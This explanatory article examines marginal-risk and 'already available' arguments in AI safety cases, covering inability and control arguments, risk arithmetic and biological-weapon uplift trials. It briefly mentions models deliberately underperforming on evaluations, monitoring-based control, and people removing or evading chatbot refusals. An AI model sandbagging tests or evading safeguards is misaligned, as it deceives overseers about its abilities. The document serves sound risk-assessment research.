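# Marginal uplift and "already available" arguments for the safety of AI models

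## What does a developer claim when it says its model adds little danger?

Companies that build advanced AI models usually publish their reasons for thinking a new model is safe to release. In the early years, the main reason was that the model was too weak for anyone to cause a disaster with it. As models improved, developers began to use two other arguments. A developer may say that its model adds little to what people can already do with books, search engines and expert advice. Or it may say that equally capable models are already available, so holding this one back would protect nobody. Researchers discuss both arguments in terms of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already existed. They are mostly concerned with large-scale harms, above all from biological and chemical weapons and then from cyberattacks, where helping a few people could hurt many.

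### Safety cases and the inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A safety case states each claim, often in a diagram, and links each test to the claim it supports. It therefore explains why passing the tests should mean that the system is safe, which test results alone do not, and it shows anyone who doubts the conclusion where to look for the weak step.

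*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety case for advanced AI could look like. The developer would have to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of deployment is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. The paper sorts the arguments for this into four categories. In an inability argument, the developer claims that its AI systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, it accepts that the systems might be able to cause one if left alone, but claims that measures such as monitoring stop them. In a trustworthiness argument, it also accepts that they have the ability, but claims that they reliably behave as the developer intends. In a deference argument, it relies on the judgment of AI advisers that have earned credibility. Clymer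 and colleagues expected developers to move through the categories in this order as models grew more powerful.

The inability argument starts with a red team, a group whose job is to think like attackers. The red team lists the ways in which users, or the AI systems themselves, could cause the catastrophe if nothing restrained them. It then designs proxy tasks, which a model would have to master before it could carry out any of the real plans. Next the developer trains the model on those tasks, for instance with human demonstrations, because a model can fail a test from lack of practice. If the model still fails, the developer has the core of its argument, but three more premises have to hold. The extra training must be good at bringing out hidden ability, the model must not gain the ability later, while in use, and the red team must be roughly as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues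 think this last premise could be difficult to justify, since attackers may combine the model with other software ("scaffolding") that the red team never tried.

An inability argument that survives all this is valuable because it doesn't rely on restraints on the model, so it still holds if thieves steal the model or the developer gives it away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. An inability argument needs tests to rule this out, so developers could no longer use it for those models, even though nobody had shown the danger to be real.

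None of the four categories covers the argument that the harm would happen anyway, but the definitions partly allow for it. Clymer and colleagues count AI systems as the cause of a catastrophe only if it would have been unlikely without the systems' direct involvement. On a strict reading, a developer's model did not cause an attack it helped with if another model would have made the attack just as likely. The definition of "cause" therefore includes a comparison with other models, but nobody has to produce evidence for that comparison.

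### Two claims about the world

A developer can make three claims about a dangerous task. The inability claim is that the model cannot do it. The small-uplift claim is that the model can help, but adds little to what people can get from books, search engines and experts. The availability claim is that the model can help, perhaps a great deal, but that people can already get equally capable models elsewhere. This last claim assumes counterfactual availability, meaning that a user whom this model refuses will find equivalent help from another model.

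Suppose a shop copies any key a customer brings in without asking whose door it opens. If the police complain, the owner has three possible replies. She can say that her machine cannot copy the security keys that protect anything valuable. She can say that it can copy them, but that a copied key helps a burglar little because he can break a window instead. Or she can admit that copied keys help burglars, but say that the kiosk at the station copies the same keys without asking questions.

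To check the claim about the machine, the police examine the machine. To check the claims about bricks and kiosks they have to go out and look at the town. If householders fit shatterproof glass, the brick stops working and a copied key becomes valuable. If the kiosk closes, or starts asking customers for proof of address, the owner can no longer shelter behind it. In neither case has anything in her shop changed. It works in the other direction too: a second kiosk could open next week and hand her an excuse she does not have today. (Even the claim about the machine depends a little on the outside world, because someone might start selling an attachment that lets it cut security keys. This is the scaffolding problem again.)

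The claim that equally capable models are already available can become easier to make without any action by the developer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that, as Bengio and colleagues report, performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. After that, it was easier to make this claim about o1, though similar scores on general benchmarks don't necessarily mean that two models would give equal help with a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues also estimate that the best closed models lead the best downloadable ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. If that lag holds, a developer whose model is alone in some ability today has a fair chance of being able to make the claim within a year.

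### Marginal risk as a subtraction

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Absolute risk is the total risk of a given harm, whatever its sources. Marginal risk is a difference between two totals:

marginal risk = R(world with the model) − R(baseline world)

Here R is the absolute risk of one stated harm over one stated period. The baseline is the set of tools, models and conditions that the developer compares its model against. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines for AI: human performance on the task, the state of the world at some past date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

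The choice of baseline can change the answer a good deal. Suppose burglars break into 40 houses a year in a town with neither the shop nor the kiosk. Either business alone would raise the figure to 50, but the two together raise it only to 51, because most burglars need just one place to copy a key. With both open, the absolute risk is 51 burglaries. The shop's marginal risk is 51 − 50 = 1 if the baseline includes the kiosk, and 50 − 40 = 10 if the comparison leaves the kiosk out of both worlds. Both subtractions are correct. The kiosk's owner can also correctly say that his business adds only one burglary, yet together the two businesses add eleven. Much of the argument over AI models depends on the same choice, between a pre-AI baseline that leaves out modern AI models and a post-AI baseline that includes the most risk-enabling ones already available.

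Uplift is narrower than marginal risk. It is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with baseline resources. An uplift study measures it by comparing people who have the model with people who have, say, only an internet connection. Marginal risk can be small despite a large uplift on a laboratory task if hardly anyone wants to make a weapon or if those who do can't get the materials. A small uplift can still matter if very many people use the model for harm. Going from uplift to marginal risk requires estimates of who would try to cause harm, how often, and what other obstacles they would face. Bengio and colleagues identify roughly this step, turning demonstrated abilities into estimates of risk, as the main evidence gap on biological and chemical risks.

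People ultimately care about the total danger, but Williams and colleagues argue for comparing the danger with and without the model because the total is very hard to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend on context, and there is little evidence from which to estimate their probability. A comparison can still be meaningful when nobody knows the absolute figures. Subtracting one from the other removes any source of danger that is the same in both cases, such as an existing state weapons programme.

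However, a claim about marginal risk also leaves out the total risk. Marginal risk can be zero whether the baseline world is quite safe or very dangerous. A safety case has to conclude that the system is acceptably safe, and "adds almost nothing" supports that conclusion only with a further premise, either that the baseline risk is tolerable or that a developer is not responsible for harm that would occur without its system. Older industries that make such comparisons can often rely on a premise of this kind. European transport regulation has a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A regulator has usually already accepted the existing system, and the new train often replaces an old one. A new AI model adds to the models already in use, most of which no regulator has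 judged acceptable.

### Where the idea came from

AI researchers took up marginal risk during a dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The developer cannot recall these models or enforce limits on their use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that even Llama-3.1-405B, a state-of-the-art open model of the time, fits on a USB stick. Open weights have large benefits. Training a leading model costs far more than most universities, small firms or poorer countries can pay (the compute for Google's Gemini cost an estimated $191 million), but they can download an open one for free, study it and adapt it to their own languages and needs. The danger is that a malicious user can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests and then run it where nobody is watching.

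Releasing a model's weights rules out half of the available defences. A control argument fails once strangers can run the model on their own computers, and a trustworthiness argument fares little better when they can retrain it. The developer can still claim inability or claim that the release adds little danger, and the second option was bound to attract attention as models improved. By November 2023, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues were weighing the risks of open release against its benefits and against other ways of reaching the same ends in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. A policy brief from the same debate, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, urged readers to consider the marginal risk of open models. According to the summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, this meant comparing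 them with closed models or pre-existing technologies. A low marginal risk supports the small-uplift claim if the baseline is pre-existing technologies, but only the availability claim if the baseline is closed models.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, March 2024) set out a six-step framework for assessing the marginal risk of an open model. Kapoor and colleagues used it to assess existing research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The framework helped explain why the marginal risk was low in some cases, but they found the research insufficient to characterise how much risk open models added beyond that of older technologies. People on both sides had been addressing different parts of the problem and starting from different assumptions.

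The idea reached governments in the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, the first full edition of a review that countries had agreed to support at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its 96 contributing experts reported that a "high-level consensus" had emerged since their interim edition of May 2024 that risks from greater openness should be evaluated in terms of marginal risk. They reasoned that a restriction should match the danger that the release itself creates. They also showed that this test can support either openness or restriction. Early studies had found that people using 2023 chatbots obtained information about biological weapons at similar rates to people with only the internet, but several other studies had found a significant increase in sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults after the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

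The experts agreed on which question to ask, but they added that most research of the time did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models, so agreement on the answers was some way off. They also described the baseline inconsistently. Their list of definitions gives existing non-AI technology as the example, while their executive summary refers to closed models or other technologies. People who cite the consensus can easily leave out the experts' condition that a company or regulator must first set a stable threshold of tolerable risk and compare the marginal risk with it. Without such a threshold, small additions that are each acceptable could add up to an unacceptable total (the "boiling frog" problem, or ratchet).

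The 2026 edition describes the assessment of marginal risk less favourably. In their section on open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues call it "one approach", say it is complex in practice, and repeat in the section's summary of key points the warning that small increases can add up. They do not say there that the consensus has broken down, and the change in wording is weak evidence that it has. Their glossary now defines marginal risk as the risk beyond that "already posed by existing models or other technologies", so the baseline explicitly includes other AI models. A developer that uses this standard can show a low marginal risk by establishing only the availability claim, even for a model that gives a novice far more help than any library would.

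Progress in measurement has been slow. Two years after Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence insufficient, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites their paper for the claim that it is still unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones.

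## How is an argument from small uplift put together?

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model adds little to the danger from ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand money to unlock them. The complete argument would run roughly as follows. Gangs of moderately skilled criminals would use the model to attack small firms. They would break into a certain number of firms each year without it, and slightly more with it. The extra break-ins would cost less per year than the developer has said it will accept.

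An argument from small uplift has six parts: a threat scenario, the actors, a baseline, an estimate of uplift, a conversion of that uplift into expected harm, and a limit on acceptable added harm. Each part needs its own evidence, and a mistake in any of them can make the conclusion wrong. If errors in the parts were independent, a developer that was 95% sure of each part would be only about 74% sure that all six were right (0.95^6).

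### The six-step framework

The framework that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for open models covers the first four parts of this argument. They adapted it from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

1. **Threat identification.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that would be. A lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and resources.
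2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Establish what already limits the harm, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what the open model adds, given the existing risk and defences. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds nothing. A model that writes phishing emails may run into filters that catch such emails whoever wrote them.
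5. **Ease of defending.** Ask how defenders could respond to the new danger, perhaps using the same models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the analysis takes for granted, such as how fast models will improve or how quickly attackers will adapt.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked one earlier study of each of seven kinds of misuse against the steps. Only the study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material completed all six. Its researchers had measured the baseline (less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated), traced most of the generated images to the open Stable Diffusion models, and reviewed the possible defences and their shortcomings. Four of the other six studies gave no evidence of marginal risk at all. The one on pandemic pathogens described the threat clearly but did not compare the model's help with what the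 internet offers or explain how a lone attacker would proceed without a model. The one on disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but Kapoor and colleagues think the larger cost is probably in distributing it through fake accounts that have to get past moderators.

Kapoor and colleagues add that these gaps don't make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models increase the risk. The studies can't show that the risk is low either, because a model's marginal risk is unknown if nobody has compared it with the internet. Most of the studies that Kapoor and colleagues checked were warnings. A developer who answers such a warning with "you have not shown any marginal risk" may be right, but that doesn't show that its own model is safe. In a safety case, the burden of proof is on the developer, who has to complete the same steps.

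Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it low for attacks on software, because attackers already had automatic tools for finding flaws, there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models for the purpose, and defenders could also use the models to find and repair the flaws first. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable. Older tools had already done much harm (one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women), but open image models let people with no skill make pictures of a chosen person, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop.

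The early 2024 verdict on software flaws rested on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half of them a year and a half later, and that AI had by then given real attackers meaningful help. These findings don't settle whether attackers or defenders gained more, but they do mean that a developer can't reuse the 2024 verdict for a new model without repeating the comparison.

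The framework does not help anyone weigh marginal risk against the benefits of a release, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It also sets no limit on acceptable marginal risk.

### Scenario, actors and baseline

A developer cannot analyse every possible attack, so it needs evidence that the scenarios it has chosen represent the danger as a whole. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, chose scenarios for a study of cyberattacks. The researchers listed types of attacker, target and method, which could combine in 560 ways. They narrowed these to nine scenarios by favouring attacks that were common in the past, dropping unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and keeping those in which they expected AI to help.

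An argument from small uplift most often goes wrong by leaving out the scenario that matters. Murray and colleagues admit that their choice of scenarios favours familiar attacks and might miss, for example, an AI agent that uses a self-spreading program to attack self-driving cars. They think this is defensible for a forecast of the next twelve months. It is harder to defend over a longer period, because a model may add most where the baseline is close to zero, and past data contain few such attacks. An argument can also define the threat too broadly. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often treat "cybersecurity risk" as a single threat, although writing malicious software and finding flaws in other people's software need separate analyses.

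Evidence about actors has to cover who would attempt the attack, how many there are, what they can already do and what they want. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that no single party has all this information. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious groups. Developers therefore tend to reason about hypothetical actors. They may also test a model on one group of people and apply the result to another, even though a model that teaches a specialist nothing may still help a beginner past a step that used to stop them.

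To set the baseline, the developer needs to know how often the attack succeeds now and how much damage it does. Crime statistics and incident reports give part of the answer, but attackers publish little about themselves, and mostly about their successes, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues found widely different values for the same statistic in different sources. They had a security expert review each baseline. To test this kind of review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring, though they tested only one expert. Biological attacks are so rare that there are hardly any past cases to learn from, and the lack of recent attacks only puts an upper bound on the baseline. The developer also has to decide which AI tools to include in the baseline.

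### From uplift to expected harm

The developer next needs to measure how much better the actors do with the model. It can run an uplift study with human volunteers, ask experts to probe the model, or score it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Murray and colleagues regard the first two as the most comprehensive but also as expensive, tied to one model and soon out of date. They chose benchmarks, which are cheap and allow comparisons between models but are a more distant proxy for a real attack. As in an inability argument, the estimate will be too low if the testers fail to draw out the model's full abilities or if the model deliberately underperforms.

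To convert uplift into harm, the developer uses a simple formula:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The marginal risk is this product with the model minus the same product in the baseline world. A model can change all three factors. It can lead more people to try, or let each attacker try more often. It can also make each attempt more likely to work and increase the damage, for instance by letting a gang that used to rob small firms rob large ones.

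Uplift trials usually measure only the middle factor, the probability of success. The researchers decide how many people take part and what task they attempt, so the trial can't show how many criminals the model would attract. Nobody gets hurt, so it can't show the harm per success either. Often the trial covers only one step of the attack, such as planning or laboratory work, so even the probability that the whole attack succeeds is partly a guess.

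To illustrate the conversion with invented numbers, suppose people attempt a rare attack 20 times a year and a common one 10,000 times a year. The model raises the probability of success for both but does not change the number of attempts.

| | Attempts a year | Success without the model | Success with the model | Relative increase | Added successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare attack | 20 | 0.1% | 0.25% | 2.5 times | 0.03 |
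| Common attack | 10,000 | 5% | 5.5% | 1.1 times | 50 |

The first model makes attackers two and a half times as likely to succeed, which adds one successful attack in about 33 years. The second improves their chances by only a tenth but adds 50 successful attacks every year. A developer that reported only the ratios could call the second model safer, even though it added far more crime.

Koessler and colleagues recommend stating added risk in absolute terms. In their example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people. A relative figure is meaningful only to someone who knows the baseline, and the baseline is often the least certain part of the argument.

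The absolute figure should also be in units of harm, because counting successes can mislead too. Suppose that each success of the common attack does $1 million of damage and each success of the rare one does $10 billion. The model then adds 50 common successes a year, or $50 million of expected harm, and 0.03 rare ones, or $300 million. In this example, the model adds more harm through the rare attack whenever one rare success does more than about 1,700 times the damage of a common one. So people can reasonably worry about small changes in the chance of a pandemic.

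Suppose the model also doubles the other two factors, so that attempts at the rare attack rise from 20 to 40 a year and the damage from each success rises from $10 billion to $20 billion. Expected harm then rises from $200 million a year to $2 billion, an increase of $1.8 billion. A developer who measured only the middle factor, even with perfect accuracy, would estimate an increase of $300 million, a sixth of the true one.

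### A limit on added harm

An uplift can be called small only relative to a limit on how much is too much. Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a risk threshold, the maximum likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. They contrast it with a capability threshold, which triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches some level of dangerous ability. In 2024 they found that developers were adopting capability thresholds but did not appear to have clear limits on risk. They also found that companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely this was.

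For a harm that already exists, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on the increase AI causes rather than on the total. The developer or regulator then has to estimate the baseline before setting the limit. Ideally, it also sets the limit before estimating the increase, because a company that sees the result first has an incentive to find it acceptable.

Limits on risk in other industries vary widely. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found limits in different industries and countries ranging from one in a million to one in a hundred billion a year. They think AI may need its own limit, based on an explicit weighing of harms against benefits, because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. That weighing also requires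 deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. These are moral and political choices, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make them.

A developer can meet a limit on risk by defining it narrowly, without reducing the danger. Dividing the danger into more scenarios makes each one look smaller, so the limit for each should shrink too. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards. When they merged the hazards into one rule, they set the combined limit at 100 in a million, about the same total. A company that kept the larger limit for every separate scenario would allow itself more risk with each scenario it added. A limit can also cover too short a period. A limit on harm within twelve months fits a company's business year, but making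 a biological weapon can take several years, and the limit would then not count a model's help with it.

Koessler and colleagues think the main objection to relying on risk limits is that risk estimates are unreliable. A company that needs a low estimate can use the uncertainty to produce one. They suggest splitting a risk into stages, such as acquiring a pathogen and then releasing it, and asking different assessors about each, so that no assessor controls the total. For now, they want risk limits to help companies choose their capability thresholds, and to inform decisions without determining them.

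### Putting numbers in

In two studies from December 2025, SaferAI tried to produce such estimates for cyberattacks. The researchers expanded the formula slightly, splitting attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attacks each one launches in a year, and success into the steps an attack requires, such as getting into the network and spreading through it. They first gave every factor a baseline value for a world in which attackers gain little or nothing from AI.

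To estimate the uplift, the researchers asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had full access to a model of a given ability. They described this ability with a benchmark task. For example, an expert would learn that a certain exercise was the hardest one the model could reliably solve, then estimate how likely a criminal gang with that model was to complete a certain step of an attack. Experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers as a group and estimated again. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 such estimates from each expert.

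The researchers combined the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. If an attack needs every step to succeed, the network multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If either of two routes is enough, it calculates the chance that at least one works. A computer runs the calculation many times, drawing values each time from the ranges an expert gave, to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

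Small uplifts on each step of an attack can multiply into a large uplift on the whole attack. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an attack has ten steps and an attacker has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. The whole attack works about 11% of the time. If a model raises the chance at each step to 85%, the attack works about 20% of the time. A developer that tested the steps one by one could truthfully report a small uplift on each, even though the model had nearly doubled the attacker's chance of success.

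For seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied more expected harm with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. In some of these, AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it mainly raised their chance of success or the damage they did. If that is right, a trial that measured only success rates would miss much of the effect in several scenarios. In the remaining two of the nine, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large firms, expected harm fell. Murray and colleagues put this down partly to a judgment that current AI tools would hinder such attackers, and partly to estimates with much narrower ranges than the baseline figures they replaced.

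Those estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five invented security specialists, and one human expert looked over the answers for implausible values. The researchers also approached 43 human security experts, but only nine took part, and they covered one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. In that scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were often lower, by up to 70%. Such errors multiply, so if three factors are each 70% too low, their product is less than 3% of what it should be. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated ones.

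The human estimates are not a firm standard either. The experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The method would also tend to make the total too low, because it probably understates rare, enormous losses and does not account for a higher chance of success attracting more attackers. If testers underestimate what models can do, the estimates for every scenario will be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published them so that experts can see which factor they disagree about, which is difficult when a risk is described only as "significant".

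Arguments about biological attacks can draw more directly on uplift studies. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti (2025), who starts from a hypothetical trial result, such as a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of science students able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and estimates how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker becomes. Other researchers assign probabilities to the claims in a safety case and combine them into an overall level of confidence. Murray and colleagues place *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) in this group. They see the same difficulty here as with the six parts of the ransomware argument, which is that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim, and simple ways of combining the claims treat them as independent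 when they may share a cause.

An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten can still support an argument from small uplift if the whole range falls below the developer's limit. Suppose a developer's experts give estimates of added ransomware damage that range from $2 million to $20 million a year. If the developer has committed to a limit of $100 million, their disagreement doesn't matter. If the limit is $10 million, the argument fails until someone narrows the range, even if the average estimate is below the limit.

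## What have uplift studies found, and how far can they be trusted?

The best way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. Researchers have published few such trials on weapons-related tasks, almost all of them in biology. The early ones found little uplift or none. Later ones found more, but the largest trial in a real laboratory had too few successes to establish whether there was uplift.

### How a controlled trial works

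Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, such as students with little laboratory experience, and randomly assign some of them to use the model. If participants chose for themselves, those who used the model might also be more motivated or skilled, and researchers couldn't tell what had caused any difference in results. The control group, which doesn't get the model, has a specified set of resources, usually the internet without AI tools. Both groups attempt the same task. Ideally, graders score the results without knowing who had the model, and researchers register their main question and method of analysis in advance so that they can't later choose whichever gives the result they prefer. The uplift is the difference between the groups' average scores, or their ratio.

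Researchers measure uplift relative to the resources the control group can use. If they bar that group from all AI tools, they learn how much the model helps compared with having no AI, but not how much it adds beyond other models.

Two groups will differ a little by luck even if the model is useless. Researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. They also report a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data. The top of that range matters most to a developer arguing that uplift is small, because it shows how large an uplift the trial could have missed.

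### The two trials of January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers planning a biological attack, with three teams assigned to each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed chatbots from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan. Eight experts in biology and security then scored each plan for feasibility on a nine-point scale.

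The plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30, slightly below the 3.52 average for the others. The p-value was 0.64, so luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about two times in three. No plan reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale. Mouton and colleagues concluded that these models could not usefully help plan such an attack.

Twelve teams can't reveal much, however. The reported figures imply a 95% interval from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better with a chatbot. Teams with identical resources also differed by more than the two conditions did: the four internet-only plans ranged from 2.99 to 4.32. Mouton and colleagues added three teams outside the main comparison, and one of them, made up of people skilled at getting around chatbots' refusals, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. They put this down to the team's careful reading of academic papers and not to the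 chatbot. (Only four experts graded its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other scores.)

The teams using one of the two chatbots complained that it refused to answer many questions, and they fell back on Google. So RAND measured the uplift from a model with its refusals switched on. That measurement is useful to a company that sells access to a chatbot, but less useful to one that publishes the model's weights, since users can train the refusals away.

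OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial the same month. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students each completed five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Experts graded the answers out of ten without knowing which participants had used GPT-4. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4 than without it, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift", and none of the differences was statistically significant.

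That last result depends on a statistical correction. Testing five measures on five tasks in two groups takes 50 comparisons, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, two or three of them will look significant by luck. A common remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here would lower it to 0.001. OpenAI used a correction of this type and added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

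The correction makes false alarms rarer but misses more real effects. That trade-off suits a scientist announcing a discovery, but a company checking whether its model is dangerous has more reason to avoid missing a real effect. OpenAI itself noted that in this setting a missed effect may be far worse than a false alarm. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, adds that with many more participants the same differences in score could have been significant in both trials. He also thinks both organisations may have overstated their conclusions, since RAND tested only planning and OpenAI only access to information. News reports went further. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, ran the headline *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search*, though OpenAI's accuracy scores had favoured GPT-4 in both groups.

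The trials provided one better reason to think the uplift was small. OpenAI found that step-by-step instructions for dangerous work were already easy to find online, yet Mouton and colleagues count only 36 attacks with biological weapons among more than 200,000 terrorist attacks in 50 years. If information is so easy to get, something else must be stopping people, probably the laboratory work, and a model that only supplies information would add little. Neither trial could show how much a model would add if it helped with the laboratory work.

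### Anthropic's ratio of 2.53

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and reported a trial in which people with access to the model did much better than the control group. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. Anthropic says it compares its models with the internet because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative.

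The online primer *Claude 4* gives the scores as 25% (± 13 points) for the control group and 63% (± 13 points) for the group with Opus 4, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had set a limit of 2.8, above which it would regard the uplift as requiring the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3, the stricter of two sets it was then using. Although the result was below this limit, Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" to be a concern. According to its *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out uplift that required the stricter safeguards, and it released the model with them.

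A ratio from such small groups is very uncertain. If each average could be off by 13 points in either direction, the true ratio could be from about 1.3 to 6.3. The limit of 2.8 is well inside that range.

The ratio also depends heavily on how well the control group does. Nobody can score more than 100%, so with a control group at 25% the ratio cannot exceed 4. With a control group above about 36%, it could not exceed 2.8, so even a model that wrote perfect plans would pass. Anthropic's control group may have been close to that level, given the 13-point margin. A limit on the ratio is therefore easier to meet when the control group is more skilled or has a better search engine, although neither makes the model less helpful. This is another reason to report the absolute difference (here 38 points) as well.

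Finally, the score measured how good the plan was on paper, and nobody knows how much an extra 38 points raises the chance of a working weapon. Specialists who tested Opus 4 separately saw substantially more risk in parts of the process, but The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* also quotes Anthropic's finding that the model made "critical errors" that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

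In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. Its entry for OpenAI was "None", although OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 was then 18 months old.

### A trial in a working laboratory

A much larger trial tested whether models help beginners with the laboratory work itself. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. From June to August 2025, they worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Five tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave participants goals and safety training but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that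 included irrelevant ones.

Chance assigned 77 people to a group with the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Graders did not know which group a sample came from, and Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure in advance: completing the three central tasks. (One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.)

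Four people with the models completed the three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, and the group with the models succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the organisers tracked.

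Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that under the model the true figure has a 95% chance of falling in that range. The estimated probability of any positive effect was about 85%.

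Hong and colleagues' trial found that AI gave beginners no significant help with building a virus, but it could easily have missed a real effect. They had expected about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but only 6.6% of the control group did. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The finding could therefore mislead readers if a newspaper or a developer's safety case quoted it alone.

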